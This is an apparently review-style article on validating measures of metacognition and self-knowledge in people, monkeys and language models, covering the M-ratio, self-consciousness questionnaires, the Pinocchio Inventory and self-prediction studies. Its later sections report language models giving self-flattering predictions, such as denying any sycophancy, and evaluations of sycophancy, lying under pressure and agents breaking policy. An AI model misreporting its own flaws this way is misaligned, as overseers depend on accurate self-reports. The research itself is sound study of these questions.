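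Other factors still affect the M-ratio. When Rahnev recoded the same ratings to make people look more confident overall, the M-ratio rose by 0.27 standard deviations. A general preference for answering "left" or "right" had no clear effect, but that analysis included only ten people. The ratio also becomes unstable when d′, its denominator, is close to zero. Rahnev advises keeping d′ above 1, which corresponds to about 69% correct.

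The number of trials matters a great deal. Rahnev correlated scores from odd and even trials, and with sets of 50 trials the correlation averaged only .42 across all the measures. With 100 it was .86. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, doubling the trials should have raised .42 to only about .60, so the figures for longer tests may be flattering. Results from different days were far less consistent:

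| Trials per day | Reliability of M-ratio across days |
|---|---|
| 50 | .16 |
| 100 | .23 |
| 200 | .29 |
| 400 | .42 |

These figures come from 70 people tested on six days. With 400 trials, d′, the measure of skill, had a reliability of .84, so skill was much more stable than measured efficiency. The uncorrected measures were also more reliable than the ratio, but Rahnev notes that this may be only because they partly measure skill. Correcting a score for skill may therefore remove much of what made it repeatable.

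Low reliability makes convergent validity hard to detect, as it does with the mirror test in chimpanzees. With 400 confidence trials, a true correlation of .50 with a trait measured at a reliability of .80 would appear as about .29, and researchers would need about 90 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. With 50 trials, the correlation would appear as about .18, and they would need about 240 people.

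Rahnev also correlated the measures with one another. The correlations averaged around .5, but all the measures use the same answers and ratings, so this is not agreement between different methods. Two measures based on explicit models of how confidence goes wrong correlated at only .03 to .15. Both are meant to measure metacognitive ability, so by Campbell and Fiske's first criterion at least one of them has a problem. Rahnev still recommends the M-ratio as the default because no alternative is clearly better.

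### Whether one person's efficiency carries over to other tasks

If the M-ratio measures a general capacity for knowing what one knows, people with a high ratio in one task should tend to have a high ratio in others. Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues tested this with 181 young adults in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* (2020). Each person did 40 trials of each of four tasks: remembering word pairs, answering general knowledge questions, judging which of two circles held more dots, and adding up the numbers in a string of letters and digits. On every trial, they chose between two answers and then rated their confidence from 0 to 100%.

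The correlations between efficiencies ranged from .28 to .69, and five of the six were clearly above zero. The exception was the correlation between word pairs and dots, at .28 (95% interval −.03 to .60). The highest, .69, was between general knowledge and dots. People's skill at these two tasks did not correlate (−.08), so skill is unlikely to explain that result.

These estimates depend on a hierarchical model, which fits all the participants at once and allows for the noise in each person's score. When Mazancieux and colleagues calculated each person's ratio separately, the correlations were only .05 to .25, and two of the six were significant. Noise could produce much of the gap. If 40 trials give a reliability near the .42 that Rahnev found for 50 trials, a true correlation of .50 would appear as about .21. In simulations, the hierarchical model recovered the true correlations better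 than separate estimates did. But the researchers had planned a different analysis before collecting the data, and the average d′ in the dots task was 0.92, slightly below the level Rahnev recommends.

The shared ability may also rely less on private information than it seems to. Mazancieux and colleagues suggest that people who do well across tasks may be good at inferring how difficult each trial is. Anyone can see that comparing 50 dots with 26 is easier than comparing 50 with 48, and most people can guess which quiz questions are hard. Difficulty is harder to judge from a pair of unrelated words, and the word-pair task had the weaker correlations. In Hampton's terms, people who rate confidence by visible difficulty are using a public mechanism, as the dolphin might have done with its tones. The M-ratio corrects for how well people do the task, but it doesn't show whether their confidence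 comes from inspecting their own memory or the question.

Later results are mixed. *Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population* reports significant correlations between a perception task and a knowledge task. *Age-related decreases in global metacognition are independent of local metacognition* tested 304 adults in six age groups and found that efficiency in memory and in perception remained correlated and changed little with age. In *Intention offloading*, efficiency correlated between two perceptual tasks but not with any measure from a memory task. Efficiency in one of the perceptual tasks also correlated with people's confidence in the other, which suggests that the efficiency ratio had not fully separated how well people knew their own accuracy from how confident they generally were.

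The same measure works with monkeys. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* tested four monkeys on 20 days in a memory task and a perception task, using how long an animal would wait for a reward as its confidence rating. All four had ratios above zero in both tasks, so their confidence carried information about their accuracy. But four animals are too few to show whether a monkey with a high ratio in one task also tends to have a high ratio in the other.

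All these studies compare tasks rather than ways of measuring confidence. The Grenoble experiment by Mazancieux and colleagues used the same rating scale for tasks on different subjects, and people who favoured the top of the scale in one task tended to do so in others. A stronger check of convergent validity would compare ratings with a different kind of response, such as betting or declining to answer, in the same people.

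### Intelligence

*Developmental trajectories of metacognitive processing and executive function* directly compares confidence judgments with intelligence in a sample ranging from childhood to older age. Participants took a confidence test, Raven's matrices (a standard test of reasoning with visual patterns), a digit-memory test and a planning puzzle. A factor analysis, which looks for common sources of variation behind a set of scores, grouped the three ability tests into one factor. The M-ratio from the confidence test was unrelated to that factor, and over 99% of the M-ratio's variance was unique.

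Unique variance includes measurement error, so this result is weaker evidence of discriminant validity than it appears. It can still put a rough limit on the link between the M-ratio and ability. If they share less than 1% of their variance, the observed correlation between the M-ratio and the ability factor is below .10. If the M-ratio's reliability is .30, correcting for its measurement error would give a correlation below about .18, leaving aside sampling error. Intelligence therefore doesn't seem to account for much of a person's metacognitive efficiency. The analysis can't show that the remaining variance reflects a stable trait, because the M-ratio was its only measure of metacognition.

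The finding may not extend to other ways of asking people what they know. The same study notes that its result conflicts with research on "feeling of knowing", in which people who can't recall an answer predict whether they would recognise it.

### Performance-corrected confidence in language models

Raw confidence scores are even less useful for comparing language models than for comparing people, because models differ greatly in how much they know. Servajean and Servajean applied meta-d′ to three models released in 2025 (GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508). The models judged whether sentences were positive or negative, whether they came from speech or writing, and whether the word "the" had been deleted. After each answer, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model did 20,000 trials of the first task and 10,000 of each of the others, which avoided the small-sample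 problems of human and animal research.

The ratios ranged from .65 to .90, so the models' ratings captured much of the available information but not all of it. Servajean and Servajean also calculated a popular uncorrected score, AUC2, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guesswork gives .50. DeepSeek's ratio was almost the same on the positive-or-negative task (.69) and the missing-word task (.71), but its d′ fell from 3.24 to 1.26 and its AUC2 fell from .80 to .57. Going by AUC2 alone, DeepSeek seemed nearly unable to judge its own answers on the missing-word task.

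The choice of score can reverse a comparison. DeepSeek had a higher AUC2 on the positive-or-negative task than Mistral had on the speech-or-writing task (.80 to .67), but a lower ratio (.69 to .77). Across the nine combinations of model and task, the rank correlation with d′ was .90 for AUC2 and .45 for the ratio. With only nine data points, a correlation of .45 can't be distinguished from zero. The correction therefore removed much of the influence of skill, though perhaps not all of it.

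This is good evidence that the models' confidence tracked their accuracy beyond what differences in skill would produce. But a second model might have predicted the errors equally well from the difficulty of the sentences, so the result is not evidence of privileged access. Servajean and Servajean explicitly leave open whether the models monitor themselves or imitate how people express confidence.

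The method also suits only some tasks. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, explains that d′ requires a choice between two alternatives, which an open-ended quiz question doesn't provide. If researchers use "correct" and "incorrect" as the two alternatives, they calculate d′ and meta-d′ from the same table, and the ratio comes out near 1 however good the model's confidence is. An earlier version of Cacioli's study made this mistake. The current version instead measures how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct disappears once one knows the model's confidence. It takes that confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer.

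Cacioli compared four small open models on 224,000 trials and originally found that more accurate models had less informative confidence, with the two rankings exactly reversed. But the automatic marker had rejected correct answers that appeared inside longer sentences, missing 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After Cacioli fixed the marking, the rank correlation weakened to −.80 on one set of questions and disappeared on the other. Faulty marking distorts both accuracy and metacognition scores, because both depend on which answers count as correct, and correcting for skill cannot undo this. With only four models, a perfect inverse ranking would also occur by chance one time in 24.

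## Self-report questionnaires for people and for language models

Researchers can score a confidence rating against the answer it refers to. Most self-awareness questionnaires have no such check, because nobody records how often a person thinks about their own feelings, so researchers rely on correlations with other measures. Most of these questionnaires are meant to measure how people represent their internal states and habits.

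### The Self-Consciousness Scale

Fenigstein, Scheier and Buss published the Self-Consciousness Scale in 1975. Respondents rate how well each of its 23 statements describes them. Ten statements measure private self-consciousness, the habit of attending to one's own thoughts and feelings. The rest measure public self-consciousness (thinking about how one appears to others) and social anxiety. UBC Sauder's *Self-Consciousness Revised* lists "I'm always trying to figure myself out" as a private item from the 1985 revision. Among undergraduates, private self-consciousness scores taken two weeks apart correlated at .79, and private self-consciousness was roughly unrelated to social anxiety.

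In 1976, Carver and Glass tested whether the scale overlapped with measures of other traits. They gave 105 male undergraduates the scale, an intelligence test, a measure of need for achievement, a test anxiety questionnaire and a temperament survey. Private self-consciousness did not correlate significantly with any of the other measures. Public self-consciousness correlated weakly with sociability and emotionality.

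The intelligence result is the easier check to pass, because an intelligence test and a self-description share neither trait nor method. Even a mediocre scale should show a low correlation between them. The private scores didn't correlate with the other measures, which relied largely on self-description too. They should have done so if people's general style of filling in questionnaires had driven the private scores.

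With 105 subjects, a correlation has to reach about .19 to be significant. The correlation between private self-consciousness and intelligence was not significant, so it was between −.19 and .19, and at the top of that range its confidence interval would extend to about .37. Students also presumably differ less in intelligence than the general population. If their spread was two-thirds as large, an observed .19 would correspond to about .28 in the general population. The study makes a strong link with intelligence unlikely, but a modest one remains possible.

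Two years later, Turner and colleagues reported on 1,395 people in six samples. All the subscales were largely independent of social desirability, the tendency to describe oneself in flattering terms. Each subscale also correlated below .25 (less than 6% shared variance) with a questionnaire on self-monitoring, the habit of adjusting one's behaviour to suit the company. Private self-consciousness correlated significantly with a thoughtfulness scale and a mental imagery scale, which is some convergent evidence. But in a sample of 1,395, a correlation of about .05 is significant, and both scales also relied on self-description.

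The private subscale may not measure a single trait. In three studies, *Reconceptualizing the private self-consciousness subscale* found that the subscale's ten items form two unrelated groups. A total score can then hide how each group correlates with other measures. If one group of items correlated .2 with intelligence and the other −.2, the total would correlate at about zero, and the scale would appear to have passed a test of discriminant validity. The participants were students with alcoholic parents and people in treatment for substance abuse, so the split may be less clear in other populations.

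### Attending to oneself and knowing oneself

The scale measures how much people say they attend to themselves, which is different from how well they know themselves. A person who is always trying to figure themselves out may still not understand themselves well.

Psychologists have often assumed that focusing on oneself makes self-judgments more accurate. Silvia and Gendolla (2001) reviewed the evidence for this in *On Introspection and Self-Perception* and found few direct tests. They argued that the indirect evidence is better explained by self-focus making people more motivated to be consistent. Such people might bring what they say into line with what they do without learning anything new about themselves.

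By contrast, *Self-Concept Differences as a Function of Private Self-Consciousness and Social Anxiety* (1983), a study of 80 people, found that self-ratings agreed more closely with friends' ratings for people high in private self-consciousness than for people low in it. Friends' ratings are valuable evidence because they come from a separate source. However, people who think about themselves a lot may also talk about themselves a lot, so their friends may be repeating what they have heard. Comparing only high and low scorers also makes a relationship look stronger than it would across the full range of scores.

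The scale's relation to experiments on self-awareness is also unclear. Experimenters often try to make people more self-aware by putting them in front of a mirror or an audience. *Private and public self-consciousness in clinical and non-clinical samples* reports that neither affected the private or public scores of 60 students. The researchers took this as evidence that the scale measures a lasting disposition rather than a passing state. That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether people with high scores are more self-aware from moment to moment.

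### Human questionnaires given to language models

Language models will answer almost any questionnaire, and researchers have given them dozens designed for people. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to check convergent and discriminant validity in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They gave 18 models two questionnaires that measure the same five personality traits, one with 300 items and the other with 44.

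A correlation requires many subjects whose scores differ, so Serapio-García and colleagues had each model play characters. They wrote 1,250 prompts combining 50 short biographies with various instructions and answer formats, and used the same prompts for both questionnaires. To pass the discriminant check, a model's correlations between matching traits had to exceed those between different traits by at least .40 on average. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions did better. Because the subjects in these correlations were prompts, the results show that a model can answer two questionnaires consistently in character, but they are not evidence that the model has traits of its own.

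Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, report convergent and discriminant validity for a questionnaire about shopping on Amazon, not self-awareness. Four older models, including GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, rated 13 statements about how useful Amazon's product recommendations are, how easy they are to use, and whether the respondent intends to buy from Amazon again. Each model completed the questionnaire 500 times, and 248 people each completed it once. To vary a model's answers, the researchers chose the first question and its answer at random, then showed the model the earlier answers as it answered each remaining question.

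Three of the four models met the usual thresholds for convergent validity, and all four met the discriminant criterion. The three topics correlated at no more than .67 in any model, compared with up to .75 in people. If one statement about usefulness has a high rating, a model may give the next one a high rating simply because the two have similar meanings. This is a simpler explanation than GPT-4o having an intention to keep shopping at Amazon, which the questionnaire measures validly by these standards. All the answers also came from one questionnaire, so by Campbell and Fiske's definitions the convergent figures are closer to measures of reliability.

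A much larger study suggests that models often respond to the answer format more than to the statements. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, compared 56 models with 20,993 people on a 300-item personality questionnaire. About half the items were reverse-keyed, which means that agreeing with them indicates less of the trait. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is an ordinary item and "I keep my cool" is a reverse-keyed one. On a scale from 1 to 5, their model of the average answers is:

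ordinary items = trait + bias

reverse-keyed items = (6 − trait) + bias

Bias here means a tendency to choose high or low numbers regardless of the statement. Respondents' average answers to ordinary and reverse-keyed items correlate negatively if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positively if they differ mainly in bias. Ignoring noise, the share of the variation due to bias is (1 + r) ÷ 2, where r is this correlation.

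For the five traits, the correlation ranged from −.69 to −.82 in people and from .61 to .81 in models, so bias accounted for 9–16% of the variation among people and 81–90% among models. Five of the models answered every item with the same number. The ten commercial models were less biased than the open ones, but still more biased than people overall.

This bias can make a test look reliable even when it measures little. Across 29 scales and tasks, Meyer and colleagues found that the consistency of a model's answers depended almost entirely on the share of reverse-keyed items (r = −.95, compared with −.41 in people). When nearly all the items were keyed the same way, Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of consistency, ranged from .85 to .96, which psychologists would normally take as a sign of a well-measured trait. When half the items were reverse-keyed, consistency fell to about zero.

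Rewording the prompt can also change a model's profile. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) repeated its questionnaires with a paraphrased prompt. Scores changed relatively little for GPT-5.4 and more for some other models. But the researchers used the two prompts at different times, so model updates may explain part of the change.

### The Pinocchio Inventory

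Researchers can also look for the main dimensions along which models' answers vary, rather than scoring models on human traits. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 human questionnaires on subjects ranging from empathy to mindfulness. One dimension, which they named after Pinocchio, explained 47.1% of the variance in the questionnaire scores, and 32 of the 45 questionnaires correlated with it above .50. The questionnaires therefore had poor discriminant validity in models as measures of separate human traits. Statements about inner life tended to fall towards one end of the dimension and socially desirable statements towards the other. Social desirability was the stronger of the two influences, although it hardly affected the Self-Consciousness Scale in people.

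In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) proposed that this dimension combines two separate ones, and built the 48-item Pinocchio Inventory to measure both. Scale A covers claims that developers might consider unsafe for an assistant to make, including distress, loss of control, personal flaws and risky wishes. Its items include "I tend to be lazy" and "Gaining power is one of my ambitions". Scale B covers claims to a pleasant inner life, such as warmth, absorption in stories and a sense of meaning. Each scale has 24 items, four of them reverse-keyed.

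The researchers explicitly followed the logic of the multitrait-multimethod matrix, writing every item in three forms so that agreement between forms could not come from shared wording. For one item on Scale B, the original statement is that it doesn't take much to evoke a happy response in the respondent. The paraphrase is "Even little things can make me happy". The third form gives a different example of the same facet, "I often catch myself smiling for no particular reason".

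They gave all three forms to 41 models, presenting each item in a separate conversation so that a model couldn't match its answers to earlier ones. This avoids the main problem with the Amazon study. The correlations were:

| What the researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same scale, different forms | .84 |
| Scale A with Scale B | .27 |
| Same scale and items, eight months apart | .93 |
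| Scale A, standard instructions against instructions to report the model's own equivalent of each state | .60 |
| Scale B, same comparison | .43 |

The first two figures clearly meet Campbell and Fiske's criteria. With 41 models, the 95% confidence interval is about .72 to .91 for the correlation of .84 and about −.04 to .53 for the correlation of .27, so the gap between them is unlikely to be due to chance. The same-method comparison uses the correlation between A and B within a single form. The scores published for each model give a correlation of about .31 between A and B when each is averaged over its three forms. The correlation within a single form can't be much higher, so the inventory passes this comparison too.

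### Three forms of one method

The three forms differ in wording, but in all of them a model reads a first-person statement and replies with a number, so agreement among them is closer to reliability than to convergent validity. Dividing their agreement of .84 by their average alpha of about .90 gives .93, which means they agree about as well as their reliability allows, almost like three versions of one test. The .84 also includes any method variance common to all written self-description.

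Response bias is one source of such variance. If one applies Meyer and colleagues' equations to a scale with 20 ordinary and four reverse-keyed items, and reverses the scores of the latter as usual, the average is:

[20 × (trait + bias) + 4 × (trait − bias)] ÷ 24 = trait + ⅔ × bias

Two-thirds of a model's bias therefore enters both its A and B scores in every form. The effect seems smaller here than it would have been in Meyer and colleagues' sample. If bias made up 85% of the systematic differences among the 41 models, A and B would correlate at about .7 even if the underlying traits were unrelated, but they correlate at about .3.

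The inventory also includes two pairs of opposites, such as feeling anxious and feeling relaxed, to detect models that agree with everything. The index of yea-saying based on these pairs correlated with Scale A at .44 to .64, depending on the form. If the correlation were .55 in every form, holding the index constant would lower a convergent correlation of .84 only to about .77. The index uses just four statements, so it can't remove all the bias, but yea-saying is unlikely to explain most of the agreement between forms.

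The instructions make a larger difference than the wording. The standard prompt told the model that it was completing a psychometric questionnaire, without specifying whom it should describe. Another prompt told it to answer as itself, using its own functional equivalent of whatever the item described. Scores under the two prompts correlated at .60 for Scale A and .43 for Scale B. If the standard scores measured how models represent themselves, the models should have ranked in much the same order under both prompts.

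Evidence from a different inventory suggests that agreement might also disappear if the question format changed. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about habits that vary among language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Models rated 240 statements about themselves and picked one of four options in each of 60 scenarios. The two formats were meant to measure the same 12 characteristics, but their rankings of the 25 models were unrelated (the correlations averaged −.07). The scenarios may have been poor measures, since there were only five per characteristic. Even so, the high internal consistency of the rating scales (alphas of at least .93) did not extend to another written format, and the ratings barely predicted the models' behaviour.

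Nobody has yet published a comparable check for the Pinocchio Inventory. An informative check would measure the same claims without a rating scale. For example, models could write freely about their day or their mistakes, and raters who don't know the inventory scores could count claims of distress and warmth. A correlation of .40 between such different methods would be better evidence of convergent validity than .84 across three sets of rating items.

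### How post-training changes the scores

Developers first train a base model to continue text, then use post-training to turn it into an assistant. According to the two-process theory, post-training affects self-description in two ways. *Persona installation* teaches the model to present itself as warm and absorbed in what it does, which raises its scores on Scale B. *Attribution gating* teaches it not to attribute distress, flaws or risky wishes to itself, which lowers its scores on Scale A.

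Plisiecki and colleagues tested this on 206 models with publicly available weights, from 11 organisations, and 183 gave enough valid answers to score. The sample included 67 models in both base and post-trained versions. On a scale from 0 to 1, B rose by an average of .20 with post-training, and increased in 62 of the 67 pairs. A changed little on average (+.04), but it rose or fell sharply in some models. In one Qwen model with 35 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), A fell from .47 to .08.

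Among base models, the number of parameters had little relation to A (r = .11), but among post-trained models the correlation was −.42, so larger models tended to make fewer claims to distress and flaws. This difference held within families of models released together, so it does not arise only because newer models are larger. Plisiecki and colleagues had not predicted it, and they say it needs confirmation in new models.

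The rise in B is harder to interpret because the researchers collected answers differently from the two versions of each model. Base models can't follow a chat format, so the researchers restricted their output to valid numbers, while post-trained models answered freely. Post-training also seems to have increased agreement overall. Scores rose by .09 to .20 on every group of ordinary items in Scale A. On the reverse-keyed items, which describe calm and self-control, the reversed score fell by .22, which means models agreed more with those too.

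Meyer and colleagues' equations can give a rough estimate of how much of the change was bias. For Scale A as a whole, the change in the trait plus two-thirds of the change in bias equals .04. For the reverse-keyed items, the change in the trait minus the change in bias equals −.22. Solving these gives a rise in bias of about .16 and a fall in the trait of about .06. If bias rose equally on Scale B, it would account for about .10 of the .20 rise there. This calculation uses only four reverse-keyed items and assumes that bias affects every item equally, but it suggests that up to half of the apparent persona installation could be a greater readiness to agree.

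Whatever the size of each process, Plisiecki and colleagues interpret the scores as products of training. They recommend the inventory for auditing how models present themselves, but say it can't show whether a model has experiences. It also can't show whether a model knows itself, because no item has a verified true answer. For example, a model that represents itself accurately should reject the Scale A statement "My heart pounds or races". Rejecting it lowers the model's score, and under the theory, that lower score is a result of gating.

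The same problem affects the best evidence for gating. The quarter of the 41 models with the lowest A scores gave distress items an average agreement of .19 when answering for themselves and .47 when simulating a typical person. Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that these models can produce claims of distress but withhold them when answering for themselves. A model that had learned not to admit to distress would show this gap, but so would one that correctly reported that people get tense and that it can't because it has no body.

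Accuracy is a less plausible explanation for Scale B, whose items include enjoying group conversations and taking pleasure in maps of faraway places. If post-training improved models' self-knowledge, they would have no obvious reason to agree more with such statements. So although the inventory converges well across its forms and separates its two scales, it probably measures something other than self-awareness. To measure self-knowledge with a similar questionnaire, researchers would need statements about things they can check independently, such as how often a model refuses a request or how long its answers usually are.

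## Language models describing their own behaviour and internal states

Researchers can check a language model's predictions about its own behaviour, whereas they have no verified answer for a questionnaire item such as "I tend to be lazy". If a model predicts that it will give up a correct answer under pressure 10% of the time, researchers can apply the pressure and count how often it does. Some researchers use predictions like this to test how a model represents its own behaviour, and others test whether it can report its internal states. In both kinds of test, a model may answer correctly without using self-knowledge, by describing a typical AI system, because developers train models on a great deal of text about AI.

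### Outside predictors as a control

A model may correctly predict that it will refuse to write a phishing email. Nearly every commercial assistant refuses such requests, so another model would make the same prediction, and so would the first model if asked about AI assistants in general. If either of those answers predicts the model's behaviour as accurately as its answer about itself, the model has shown only general knowledge. Researchers testing for self-knowledge therefore look for privileged access, which is information a system has about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks.

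Studies of self-description in language models use two main controls to check discriminant validity. In a cross-model control, a second model predicts the first model's behaviour from the same evidence, which tests whether skill at prediction is enough to explain accurate self-description. In a generic-subject control, the same model answers the same question about AI systems in general, which tests whether knowledge of typical AI behaviour is enough.

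Binder, Chua and colleagues introduced the current form of the cross-model comparison in *Looking Inward* (2024), and credit Kadavath and others (2022) with an earlier version. They fine-tuned a model (trained it further) to predict properties of its own answers to particular prompts, and fine-tuned a second model on the same records of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the second model. For GPT-4o, the figures were 49.4% and 36.6%. On a sycophancy task, which involved predicting whether a user's opinion would sway the answer, the first model had no advantage, scoring 74.5% compared with 76.5% for the second.

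Binder and colleagues suggest that the models succeed by self-simulation, in which a model works out the answer it would give and then reports the property it was asked about. A person asked for the last digit of their answer to 17 × 6 can do the same by calculating 102 and saying "2". An outside model can't run the first model's computation, so self-simulation counts as privileged access. But it may require only the ability to answer the original question, without any representation of oneself.

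### Predicting behaviour in nine evaluations

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, applied both controls on a large scale and without fine-tuning in the main experiments. They tested six small or medium-sized models, plus three larger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 12 model entries. The nine behavioural evaluations included tests of factual knowledge, demographic bias, sycophancy, lying under pressure and misconduct by models acting as agents.

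Each evaluation has several conditions. For sycophancy, a condition is an academic subject, and the behaviour is how often the model abandons a correct answer when a user insists on another one. The model predicts a rate for each subject, and Blandfort and Pawar correlate the predicted rates with the measured ones. A high correlation means that the model can tell where it is more likely to give way. These are the averages over all models and evaluations:

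| Evidence given | Who answered, and about whom | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | .04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | .16 |
| The model's past behaviour | The model, about itself | .19 |
| The model's past behaviour | An outside model, about this model | .28 |
| The exact test items | The model, about itself | .24 |
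| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | .28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, each about itself (averaged) | .35 |

Direct self-report was almost useless. Showing the models the exact items helped, but it helped about as much when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" as when they were asked about themselves. The difference between the two correlations has a 95% confidence interval from −.10 to .03, so any average benefit from asking a model about itself is very small.

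The .35 correlation for other models' averaged answers makes self-knowledge look weaker than it is, because averaging removes noise. If ten models' answers each correlated .25 with a target's behaviour and .45 with one another, their average would correlate about .35 with that behaviour. A fairer comparison is between a model's answers and those of only one other model. Here, a model's answers correlated .27 with its own behaviour and .25 with other models' behaviour, a self-advantage of .02.

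Noisy measurements of behaviour could also produce low correlations. For sycophancy, Blandfort and Pawar used only 20 questions per subject, so even a perfect predictor would not reach a correlation of 1. Its highest expected correlation, the noise ceiling, is the square root of the reliability of the measured rates. With a reliability of .64, the ceiling is .80, and a correlation of .24 is 30% of the ceiling. Blandfort and Pawar excluded model-evaluation combinations with a reliability below .50. In the rest, models that saw the exact items reached a median of 27% of the ceiling, so noise doesn't explain most of the failure.

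Another possibility is that there was little for the models to know about themselves in particular. If all models behave alike, general knowledge is all anyone needs. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of a model's behaviour is specific to it from r, the correlation between its measured rates and the average rates of the other models:

model-specific share = 1 − (r ÷ noise ceiling)²

If r is .60 and the ceiling is .80, the shared part is .75², or about .56, and the model-specific share is .44. The estimates ranged from about .04 for factual knowledge, where models find the same subjects hard, to about .97 for agents' violations of company policy. A model could hardly show self-knowledge on the first of these, so the evaluations with the largest model-specific shares are the most informative. There were three, and on each of them the models saw the exact items:

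| Evaluation | Own answer | Answer about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic bias in decisions | .26 | .26 | .29 |
| Airline agent breaks policy | .11 | −.09 | .24 |
| Airline agent passes customer to a human | .22 | .02 | .21 |

On the two airline evaluations, asking about "you" worked better than asking about AI agents in general. This difference is not clear evidence of self-knowledge, because other models' answers about themselves did at least about as well. Something about the wording of the question probably helped. The airline figures are also imprecise, because each rests on seven conditions. For a single model, a correlation of .11 would have an interval from about −.70 to .80. Averaging over models narrows this, but all of them faced the same seven conditions.

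Predictions from the exact items still correlated .12 with a model's own behaviour (interval .05 to .20) when the average behaviour of other models was held constant. This small remaining correlation could reflect some self-knowledge. As Blandfort and Pawar point out, it could also come from reading the items well in ways that the other models' average behaviour does not capture.

### Flattering answers and larger models

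The one clear effect of the word "you" was that models predicted more favourable rates for themselves than for a generic agent. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, their predictions for themselves were 15 percentage points lower, or 9 points lower when they were shown the exact items. On factual knowledge, where a high rate is creditable, their predictions for themselves were higher. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, but the pattern resembles the Pinocchio Inventory finding that many assistants attribute few flaws to themselves.

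A bias of this kind need not lower a correlation, because subtracting 15 points from every prediction leaves their order unchanged. But it can do so when predictions reach zero. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give way to pushback 0% of the time in every subject. A constant prediction can't track differences between subjects, and Blandfort and Pawar scored it as a correlation of zero. The .04 correlation for direct self-report therefore partly reflects denial, and a model might have more information about its own behaviour than its self-reports show.

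Researchers tested whether deniability would uncover hidden self-knowledge by using a list experiment, a survey method for embarrassing questions. The model reports only how many behaviours on a list it would engage in, and the experimenters compare totals for lists with and without the sensitive behaviour. In six smaller models and four evaluations, the resulting estimates had a correlation of .00 with behaviour (interval −.09 to .10). Deniability did not uncover hidden self-knowledge, though a model that is poor at estimating such totals would also produce this result.

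On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was only .02 higher for larger models than for smaller ones, with an interval from −.12 to .17, so a modest improvement remains possible. Where larger models were better at predicting their own behaviour, they improved about as much at predicting other models. On this evidence, more capable models know more about how AI assistants behave but show no detectable gain in self-knowledge.

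### Studies that find a self-advantage

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) found that models not fine-tuned for self-prediction still generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = .021). In each of the four tasks, the model had to respond without first reasoning in writing. It had to predict a particular word of its own answer, predict which side it would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning, identify which of five similar questions had produced one of its answers, or guess a secret word from clues written by another copy of itself.

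A self-advantage can be ambiguous. In the last task, two copies of a model have the same associations, so one copy's clues suit the other even if neither copy represents itself. In the dilemma task, GPT-5.2's answer was closer to its considered choice when it was asked to predict that choice than when it was asked to decide immediately. But Naphade and colleagues conjecture, from their analysis of another model, that asking for a prediction produces a broader and more careful analysis of the dilemma. If so, an instruction to decide carefully might work equally well without mentioning the self.

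The four tasks also give little evidence of convergent validity. Across the ten models in the published score table, the six correlations between tasks range from −.30 to .56 and average about .04. With so few models, each correlation is very imprecise, and nearly all the models score above 90% on the clue task. Still, Naphade and colleagues conclude that the tasks measure distinct capabilities, so it is hard to treat an average across them as a score for one trait called introspection.

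*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of its answer helps other models predict its behaviour. The control was an explanation from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were more helpful in every family tested. This advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which do not reason in writing, so access to written reasoning cannot be the only explanation. A simpler explanation is that a model's account of an answer reveals its general preferences, which would help others predict its behaviour even if the model has not inspected how it reached the answer.

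*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest advantages for models explaining themselves. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". The researchers then trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether Qwen's answer would change without the hint, and to what. Qwen got both parts right 83.4% of the time and Llama 58.1%. Before training, Qwen scored only 8.9%, so whatever access it had to its own computations was of little use until it learned how to report.

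### Studies that find no self-advantage

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a broader version of the hint experiment and got a different result. An automated investigator looked for odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers produced by a piece of code. The error almost disappeared when the investigator renamed the variables "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The investigations produced thousands of claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour, and the researchers could check each claim by running the edited prompt repeatedly.

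On the yes-or-no part of their hint task, Li and colleagues found that Qwen scored 87.0 when predicting itself, while Llama scored 70.5 when predicting Qwen. A later study used nearly the same pair of models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It trained each model on claims about itself and, separately, on claims about the other model, with 23,944 examples in each case. For claims about either model, the other model matched the one trained on claims about itself when tested on about 1,400 to 1,500 new claims. An advantage as large as the one Li and colleagues found would have been obvious in this study.

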